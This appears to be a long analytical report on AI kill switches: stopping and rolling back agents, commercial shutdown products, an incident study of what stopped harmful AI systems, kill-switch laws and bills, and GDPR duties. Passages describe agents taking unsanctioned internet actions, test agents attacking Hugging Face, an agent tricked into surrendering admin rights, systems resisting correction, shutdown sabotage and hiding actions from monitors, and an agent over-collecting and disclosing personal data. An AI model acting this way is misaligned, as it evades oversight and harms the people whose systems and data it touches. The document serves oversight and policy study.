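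The switch could become a target. Anyone who stole the key that authorises the command could shut down every chip that accepts it, perhaps including those in hospitals or power companies. If the design needs regular renewal, a fault in the renewal service would also stop chips that were working properly. An owner might have to replace a chip to fix a flaw in its circuits. The holder of the key would also have power over every owner of such a chip, so a government might not want its hospitals to depend on a switch controlled by a foreign company.

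### A payment that the agent has already sent

An opinion article in Gulf News gives a hypothetical example in which someone stops an AI agent after it has sent a payment instruction to another system. Suppose the instruction is for £20,000 and reaches the company's bank at 10:00, and the operator stops the agent at 10:01. Ending the process, revoking the agent's credentials or unplugging the machine would not withdraw the instruction, because it is already in the bank's system.

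The operator has to find out whether the payment is still pending. If it is, an employee can try to cancel it, but will need bank access that doesn't depend on the credentials the company has just revoked. If the bank has already paid, the company has to ask for the money back. It should also check whether the agent sent other payments, scheduled any for later or changed a supplier's bank details.

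This is much easier with a reliable record of what the agent did. The NCSC wants organisations to protect an agent's activity logs and, where possible, make them impossible to alter. Even an unaltered log may be incomplete. If the stop comes after the bank has received the instruction but before the harness has recorded the bank's confirmation, the log shows an unfinished payment. An agent that restarts from this log may pay the supplier twice. Giving each payment a unique reference prevents this, provided the bank refuses to process the same reference again.

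Bengio and colleagues assign the duty to revert an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs. This may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform provider, or both. In the payment example, neither controls the bank. They can ask it to cancel the payment but can't cancel it themselves, so the duty can only cover effects they are able to revert.

It is therefore safer to limit what the agent can send. As Gulf News points out, an agent that reviews invoices doesn't need permission to release money. A company that wants the agent to make payments could hold each one in its own queue for an hour, so staff have time to delete it after a stop. For some repetitive work, a company may not need an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and others, 2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations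 to consider simpler solutions that may carry less risk.

### A safe state for half-finished work

Stopping an agent keeps it from doing further harm, but the stop itself can do damage by leaving the system the agent was working on in an unsafe state. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports Check Point's example of a software migration that an agent leaves half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database as it goes. If it stops after 6,000, neither database is complete, and staff who look up a customer in only one of them may conclude that the customer doesn't exist.

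Someone has to finish or reverse the move to reach a safe state, and both take preparation. The agent could copy the records in batches of 500 and leave the old database intact until a person has checked the new one. After a stop, the harness would discard any incomplete batch, and staff could keep using the old database. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea from Google Cloud, "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. They also cite a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which calls for immediate rollback when a monitor detects anomalous behaviour.

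Some actions can't be undone. An operator can restore a changed file but can't take back an email that a customer has read. A deleted database is recoverable only if the agent had no access to the backup, and the mistake at PocketOS was that the agent did have access. A person should approve such actions before the agent takes them, since stopping the agent afterwards won't reverse them.

Winding down also takes time, and someone has to decide whether the agent or a separate program does it. The agent may be quickest because it already has the details of its work. But if an attacker has taken control of the agent, letting it run for another minute may be the worst choice. A separate program with fixed instructions could do the job instead, although its designers would have to anticipate the states in which an agent might leave its work.

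Check Point similarly distinguishes an agent under an attacker's control from one that is too determined to finish its task. The hijacked agent needs an immediate, automatic stop, because people can't react fast enough. For the overeager agent, which Check Point considers much more common, it recommends "agentic steering", in which a program compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative. In Check Point's research experiments, blocking an action and suggesting an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. The company has a product to promote, and its experiments don't show how well steering would work in a customer's business. Check Point also warns that users will work around a switch that interrupts them too often, which is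 plausible and applies to any automatic stop.

Before restarting the agent, staff need to check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for scheduled work that is still active. Gulf News recommends deciding beforehand who may stop an agent and who may approve restarting it. The technical team may know how to disconnect the agent without knowing how the interruption will affect the business.

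### Commercial kill switches

JetStream Security released AI Kill Switch in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, the company says the product can stop one agent while the others keep running. The product maps each agent's permissions and links every action to a responsible person. It stops an agent by revoking its permissions, which the operator can restore later. It also records each action and its time, so a company can show who stopped the agent and why.

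CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, announced its own AI Kill Switch in November 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports the company's claim that a security team can end an agent where it runs, prevent it from starting again and cut off its access to the company's network. Because CrowdStrike's switch acts on the process and the network, it should stop an agent that has picked up a stray password, if the agent runs on a machine that the product covers. JetStream's switch acts on credentials, so it should reach an agent on someone else's computer if the agent uses permissions that the product has mapped. Both descriptions come from the vendors, and neither article reports an independent test.

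Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier for a security team than knowing which one to stop, acting in time and proving afterwards what the agent did.

It is hard to detect when an agent should be stopped. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them go wrong. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other sessions, which is about 100 false alarms. If every alarm triggers an automatic stop, about eleven in twelve stops interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If a person checks each alarm first, the harmful sessions continue in the meantime.

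OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is a compromise between the two. According to Gulf News, OpenAI pauses the activity unless on-call staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Read literally, this lets the activity continue for up to half an hour, while the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained an incident in its own tests within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July 2026. By then, agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. An hour is fast for people who have to investigate first, but stopping an agent that late mostly limits further damage.

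Operators can make it more likely that someone is watching. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. It also wants named people to be responsible for each agent's activity.

### How well anyone has tested the layers

Most of the controls are much older than AI agents. Administrators have ended processes, revoked passwords and blocked network connections for decades, and these tools work as intended on ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues find that the most mature tools are for principles that developers inherited from security engineering, while security among several agents remains an open problem. The NCSC expects its advice to change as evidence accumulates.

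Far less evidence exists on how the controls work together against an agent that searches for a way around them. ShutdownMod and similar tests don't show whether revoking a key or cutting a connection ends the agent's activity. An organisation could measure this directly in a stand-down drill by recording how long the agent kept acting after the stop, which jobs survived and whether staff could restore the system to a safe state. An outside tester could repeat the drill with an agent instructed to evade the stop, since a cooperative agent would not look for gaps.

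Bengio and colleagues limit their principles to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, which excludes an agent that works as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goal. They also leave the permanent retirement of agents to future research. Retiring an agent means revoking its credentials, ending its background tasks and sub-agents, releasing its rented computers, and deleting or exporting its data while preserving the evidence an auditor might need.

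## What incidents and laws show about who can stop a system

A working stop is of little use if the people who control it don't know about the harm, or if those who know can't make anyone use it. Records of past incidents give some idea of how often this happens. *The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines about 1,400 of these records to find what stopped each system or, if nothing did, what was missing.

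### What stopped harmful systems

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue in which a non-profit collects reports of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. He gave both models the same reports but not each other's answers. He fixed the categories before the models began. He settled the rules for resolving disagreements after seeing how the models disagreed on 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set.

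He then removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
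| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off acted in real time | 32 |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Automatic cut-offs, the closest match to the popular idea of a kill switch, account for only 13% of the stops in the table. The table shows who or what triggered each stop, but Microsoft also needed a technical means of taking Tay offline, so the low share doesn't show that the technology mattered less than the institutions.

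Perez's count of stops excludes apologies, later repairs, lawsuits, and withdrawals made after the harm was over. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The mall and Uber both acted after their accidents were over, so the rule is hard to apply consistently.

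### Missing authority and missing technology

Among the 972 incidents in which no one stopped the system, Perez found 340 in which someone could have used an existing stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible but didn't exist, and he recorded whether the missing element was legal authority or technology.

His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, and the courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. His example of missing technology is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky. Nobody had yet built a system that could recognise that hazard in time.

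The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways, by type of harm and by how autonomous the system was.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
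| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The missing element was usually authority, except in cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems. Of the 30 technical gaps among autonomous systems, 23 involved vehicles or robots. Six involved software agents, too few to show what is usually missing when a language-model agent goes wrong.

"Missing technology" also doesn't always mean a missing off switch. Of the 51 technical gaps in incidents of physical harm, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A company can switch off its chatbot, so the missing technology was probably a way to recognise a dangerous conversation in time. The driver of the Tesla could also brake if he saw the lorry. A law that required only an off switch would not have filled these gaps.

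Perez found only two cases among the 1,213 incidents in which a system interfered with its own interruption. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case shows that a system worked out how to avoid being stopped, since a driving fault or a failed repair could have produced the same behavior. The data end before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

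### How reliable the counts are

The two models gave the same answer for 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, 80% on what had stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak.

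Much of the disagreement was about operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to. One coder might call that an available stop that nobody used, while another might say that no one had the authority to require it. The models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. When no other rule settled a case, Perez counted the stop as available, which lowered the count of absent stops. Under either label, the open question is whether anyone else should have been able to make the operator switch the system off.

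The finding that authority was missing in 506 cases also depends on how the study treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. Perez made it a rule to classify these harms as legal gaps, because he considered the main problem to be the lack of a duty to remove the material and of a remedy that works across borders. Both models' explanations cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%. Some of them might have been legal gaps even without the rule, so 41% may be too low, but Perez says the result depends heavily on this choice.

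The 80% share of incidents without any stop is less sensitive to the coding. It is 83% among incidents that both models classified identically, and would be 86% if Perez had resolved the contested cases the other way. But both models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five.

The study is better evidence of how stops fail than of how often they fail. Even perfect coding of the incidents wouldn't show how often people manage to stop AI systems in general, because an operator who stops a system before it does any harm has little reason to report it, and journalists have little reason to write about it. Public harms such as deepfakes also attract more reports than failures that stay inside a company, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later.

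### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. The same model, with some safeguards lifted, was available to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but led the company to withdraw both versions from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the public model down.

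The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. According to *The Law of Stop*, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process with clear rules. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July.

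This case shows that a company hosting a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer within hours, and that a government can make it do so. It gives no evidence about whether models would interfere with a shutdown, because the models had no part in the decision and were not causing the harm that worried the government.

In July, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cyberattack abilities, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff, helped by the company's own agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. No one with authority over the attacking agents was involved in this first stop, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test only days later.

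Hugging Face controlled its own systems and could protect them without anyone's permission, but it could not shut down agents running elsewhere and didn't know whom to ask. OpenAI could end its own test, but for days it did not know that its agents were behind the attack. A legal power to order OpenAI to stop would not have helped during those days, because officials would not have known where to send the order. The case supports better monitoring and faster information sharing at least as strongly as it supports a new power to shut systems down.

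### Seven binding laws

Perez also compared forty documents that govern AI, including national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in seven of them. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out general laws, such as those on vehicles, which can also allow authorities to take an AI system out of use.

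| Law | What it requires or allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers must build a stop into high-risk systems, and organisations using them must suspend use when they see a risk | No public authority can order anyone to press the button |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the user has disabled the labelling of AI content | The system keeps running for everyone else |
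| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service | Regulators suspend a service only if the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat, and keep the records | Nothing provides for stopping the underlying model |
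| Korea's informatisation law | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No single agency is responsible |
| Korea's AI law (2026) | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | The order comes only after an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require suspension | The main trigger is an incident that has already happened |

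Only the EU law, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law deal with stopping a running system. The others apply to a service or to one customer's right to use it. None of the seven laws specifies the order for shutting down an agent's parts, who may authorize a restart, or what evidence a restart requires. Only the Chinese rules of 2026 require a provider to keep records when it stops a service. No law in the survey covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's software.

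Companies' voluntary policies don't fill these gaps. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, or halting its development, but not for stopping a model already running. Under Microsoft's standard, developers must make sure that overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, but they don't have to build a way to interrupt it.

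### The European stop button

The best-known legal requirement for a kill switch is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

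The provider has to build the stop mechanism, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to appoint someone to oversee it. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence should lead the overseer to stop the system. Its introductory text says that a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override itself. This comes close to ruling out one way a system could interfere with being stopped, but it doesn't cover what a system learns from being stopped.

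Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act separately requires the deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes the instructions and knows most about the system, while the deployer usually can't inspect the model. A hospital might therefore have a duty to stop using a system but lack the information to know when it should. The provider's duties can also move away from the company with the most control, because another firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it becomes the provider. The original company must still help the new provider comply, but the Act ties this help mainly to certification and doesn't mention stopping the system.

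Public authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market, but these powers work slowly and were not designed for an agent that can do damage in seconds. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, a national authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

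A stop button also needs someone to press it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone present had the right to press it, and the danger was visible. A person overseeing an AI system has a harder job, because they may watch for weeks without needing to intervene and tend to trust the system's output even when it is wrong.

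### Proposals in the United States

As of early October 2026, no US federal law gave anyone the power to stop an AI system in operation. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release, and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to interrupt the model.

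California nearly enacted a broader law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering the model, its training and every modified version under their control. In some circumstances, the duty would also have applied to operators of large computing clusters. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

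US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. By that description, the bill might not cover a model still in internal testing, even though the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

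The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". Such an incident could involve an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to limit access, cut the system's computing power or disable one ability.

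The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers, so an order to stop a model that has sabotaged its own shutdown can succeed only if the company has a control the model can't reach. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), breaches could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order.

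Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to add delay. The objection prevented quick passage, but the Senate did not vote the bill down.

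Other proposals would regulate companies or AI development. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the national standards institute to develop ways to find and control agents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals was close to passing in mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote, and the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

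### Should the law require a switch?

Lieu argues for a mandate because AI companies have no legal duty to be able to shut down their own systems. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), he argues that this gap matters more now that AI carries out financial transactions and cyber operations instead of just answering questions. Even a company that can stop its system has reasons not to, since it would lose revenue and customers. The incident study partly supports this argument, because operators often could have stopped a harmful system but nobody could make them do it.

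Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power in time. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to respond immediately to a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since the victim had ended the intrusion before anyone knew who was behind it. But the AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain their own controls, which they could use without waiting for an order. These controls could help even if emergency orders came too late, provided the company noticed the problem.

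Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This worry is reasonable if the standard is badly written, but it matters less here because the three leading developers' frameworks contain no commitment about stopping a running model, so a legal minimum would have none to weaken. Regulators could also raise the standard over time by requiring companies to show in regular drills that they can stop a model.

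#### There is no single plug

An agent's work can spread across systems that several companies control, so a law that requires only the model's developer to have a switch would miss much of the problem. Perez therefore proposes requiring every party that controls one of these systems to agree, before anyone deploys the agent, on a plan for interrupting it. In an emergency, the proposal would let a public agency give orders to cloud companies as well as developers.

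This may or may not work across borders. When the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". National laws could force the companies within their reach, but a court order in one country won't stop a copy of a model on a private computer in another. The proposal is strongest for large commercial systems, because governments can identify their operators.

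#### Stopping can do harm

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt most makers of such software, but the software might run on a large model that the Act covers. If the government shut that model down, the doctors would lose their tool. Even an order aimed at other users could have this effect, as the June order did.

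The bill partly addresses this through limited orders and by letting the government require companies to be able to switch services to a backup or an older version of the model. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or maintaining the water supply. This would be expensive, and a hospital that has used an AI system for years may no longer have enough staff who can work without it. But without such preparation, officials may hesitate to stop a dangerous system for fear of what else would fail.

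#### The power can be misused

A government that can order a company to shut down its model could use that power to punish the company or favour a rival. Thierer thinks the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the problems its sponsors have in mind. The June order makes this concern more concrete because the government stopped two commercial products worldwide without publishing its evidence.

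The same case can support a dedicated law. The government could already stop the models with an export-control order, and it issued that order without publishing its reasons or stating conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that every stop order give reasons, specify the activity to be stopped, expire soon unless the agency shows it is still needed, and state what the company must do to resume. The AI Kill Switch Act includes some of this. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, the secretary would have to decide within five days, and a federal court could then review the order. But the company would have to obey in the meantime, and the bill sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls, a future government could bypass the new safeguards by issuing another order like the one in June.

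People outside the government could also misuse a switch. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Each additional person the law authorises to order a stop gives attackers another identity to imitate. Perez therefore wants a system outside the agent to check who sent each order and whether that person is authorised to give it, and then to carry out the stop without the agent's cooperation.

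## Whether a kill switch would give a data controller meaningful control

Lawmakers have mostly written stop requirements, such as the one in the EU AI Act, with dangerous systems in mind. An AI system can also harm people by misusing their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) holds the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, responsible for such misuse. A kill switch would let the controller stop a misuse that is under way, but would do little about the copies, notes and decisions that the misuse had already produced, for which the controller is also responsible.

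### What the law expects of a controller

Under Article 4(2) of the GDPR, "processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including storing it. If a kill switch stops an agent but the agent's notes stay on a disk, the controller is still processing the personal data in them and needs a lawful basis to keep them, even if no program opens them again.

The controller must also be able to act on one person's data without affecting anyone else's. The table lists the controller's main duties and how far stopping an agent helps to meet each one.

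| Duty of the controller | GDPR article | What stopping the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the purposes and means of processing | 4(7), 24 | Nothing, because these decisions come first |
| Use data only for compatible purposes, and no more data than necessary | 5(1)(b) and (c) | Ends a wrongful use, but only after it has begun |
| Restrict the use of a person's data, for example while she disputes its accuracy | 18 | Halts work on everyone's data and leaves her record unmarked |
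| Stop using data when a person validly objects | 21 | Lasts only until someone restarts the agent |
| Erase data and tell those who received it | 17, 19 | Erases nothing and tells no one |
| Build protection into the system | 25 | Can be one of the measures |
| Give processors binding instructions | 28, 29 | Does not reach a processor's own systems |
| Report breaches to the authority and, if the risk is high, to the people affected | 33, 34 | Limits the breach but leaves the duty to report it |

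Suppose one of a company's 5,000 customers disputes a debt on her record and asks the company to restrict its use. The company may keep the entry but generally can't use it until it has checked the facts. Stopping the company's AI agent with a kill switch would interrupt service to the other 4,999 customers, and the agent would use the disputed debt again as soon as it restarted. Hiding her record from the agent would meet the request without stopping the agent.

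### Who is responsible when the agent decides

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In a background paper for an international meeting of privacy regulators, the EDPS (2016) asked who the controller is for an autonomous machine that can teach itself, but left the question open for discussion. The paper doesn't mention kill switches. The EDPS observed that data protection law applies mainly to controllers, with few rules for the other companies involved in building an AI system. It thought protection by design could work only if all of them applied the principles.

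The machine can't be the controller, because Article 4(7) reserves that role for a person, a public authority or another body. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, from the law firm Bristows, identifies a difficulty in working out which person or body is the controller if the agent is making decisions about purposes and means. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, defines controllers as the main decision-makers, who have overall control over purposes and means. If an agent chooses its own sources and tools, it may seem that nobody fits this description.

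*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an AI agent as a means that the controller has chosen for its processing. It compares booking an employee's business trip through an office assistant, a travel agency, and an AI agent that notices the trip in the employee's calendar. The basic legal analysis is the same in each case, but the controller also has to examine whatever the agent adds, such as a memory or extra recipients of the data.

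The AEPD also treats the agent's degree of autonomy as a design decision that the controller must document and justify with evidence. The controller remains responsible for an autonomous agent because it decided to allow that autonomy. Suppose an agent that answers complaints starts compiling a list of customers who seem likely to leave. Although the company didn't choose this purpose, it chose the agent and gave it access to the records, so it has to notice the new use and then either end it or establish that it is lawful.

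This reasoning works well for the company that deploys the agent, but less well for the services the agent calls on. According to the AEPD, an outside service that receives personal data to carry out part of the controller's task is usually a processor. If it uses the same data for its own purposes, such as training a model, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. The deploying company can then stop its own agent but cannot directly control what the service does with its copy of the data.

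### What the Spanish guide recommends

The AEPD describes four degrees of agent autonomy. At the lowest, the agent proposes an action and a person carries it out. At the second, the agent and the person work together. At the third, the agent acts but consults a person or waits for approval. At the highest, the agent acts while a person observes. A kill switch matters most at the highest degree, where stopping the agent may be the observer's only way to intervene. It adds little at the lowest, where nothing happens until a person acts.

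The AEPD recommends having a person approve actions that can't be undone, rather than relying on a stop afterwards. Its examples are permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. For other actions, such as changing a customer's address, it says the controller should consider whether it needs a way to reverse them.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the practical measures in the AEPD's guide also include circuit breakers, which cut an agent off when something goes wrong, and hard limits on the number of steps it may take. A step limit would end the endless planning loops that the AEPD warns about, but it would do little to protect personal data, because an agent can send a whole customer file to the wrong place in one step.

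An agent may store facts about people, records of past cases and rules for doing its work, and its activity logs also contain personal data. The AEPD advises controllers to separate memory by purpose, case or user, set strict deadlines for deletion, and allow persistent memory to be switched off. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. Stored data remains in place after such an instruction, as it does after the agent is stopped.

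### An agent stopped after twenty minutes of disclosure

Suppose an energy company uses an agent to draft replies to 200 complaints about bills. On a Tuesday morning, the following happens.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts work with permission to read the whole customer database |
| 09:10 | It has opened 600 records, 400 of them about people who did not complain |
| 09:20 | It has stored notes on 150 customers in its long-term memory, including one who pays late because she is having chemotherapy |
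| 09:30 | It begins sending the notes to an outside translation service, four a minute |
| 09:50 | An employee notices the traffic and stops the agent |

The stop does some good, because the agent no longer reads records, writes notes or sends them to the translation service. By 09:50, it has sent 80 of the 150 notes and would have sent the other 70 within 18 minutes, so the switch has prevented a disclosure about the customers in those 70 notes.

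For the other 80, it came too late, and all 150 notes are still in the agent's memory.

| Where the data are | After the stop | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | The agent can no longer read it | Narrow the agent's permissions before restarting it |
| Agent's memory | All 150 notes remain | Block access, then delete the notes it has no reason to keep |
| Activity logs | Copies of notes and instructions may remain | Limit access and set a date for deletion |
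| Translation service | It has 80 notes and may still be working on them | Tell it to stop, delete them and confirm |
| The service's subcontractors | They may have copies | Have the service pass on the instruction |
| Any model trained on the notes | It may have learned from them | Find out whether this happened and what can be removed |

How much the company can do about the translation service depends on that service's legal role. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives a similar example in which an agent disclosed data to summarisation and translation services that nobody had vetted. Whether each service is a processor or an independent controller has to be assessed from what it actually does.

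If the translation service is a processor, Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to follow the company's instructions and to delete or return the data when its work ends. The company can use this contract to have the 80 notes deleted. But if the agent found the service by itself, there may be no contract. The AEPD warns that an agent might accept terms or give consent on a user's behalf, which could create a relationship the company doesn't know about. If the service is an independent controller, the company can ask it to delete the notes, but the service decides how to respond, subject to its own duties under the GDPR.

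The service may also be outside the EU. The IAPP notes that a transfer abroad needs a legal tool, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, and a risk assessment. If the company had neither at 09:30, stopping the agent at 09:50 doesn't make the first 80 transfers lawful.

The disclosure may well count as a personal data breach. Article 33 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives a controller 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the employee recognised the breach at 09:50 on Tuesday, the company has until 09:50 on Friday. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when the risk is high. Under either rule, stopping the agent doesn't pause the deadline, so a company that treats the stop as the end of the incident could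 miss it.

### Deleting what the agent wrote

The notes in the agent's memory can cause harm even though the agent is off. If the company's sales agent shares that memory, it could read about the customer's chemotherapy at 10:30 and use it to decide what to offer her. The AEPD also warns that if a customer-service agent's memory isn't divided up, a customer could use carefully worded questions to draw out information about other customers. The company therefore has to close the memory to every agent, including those that worked properly.

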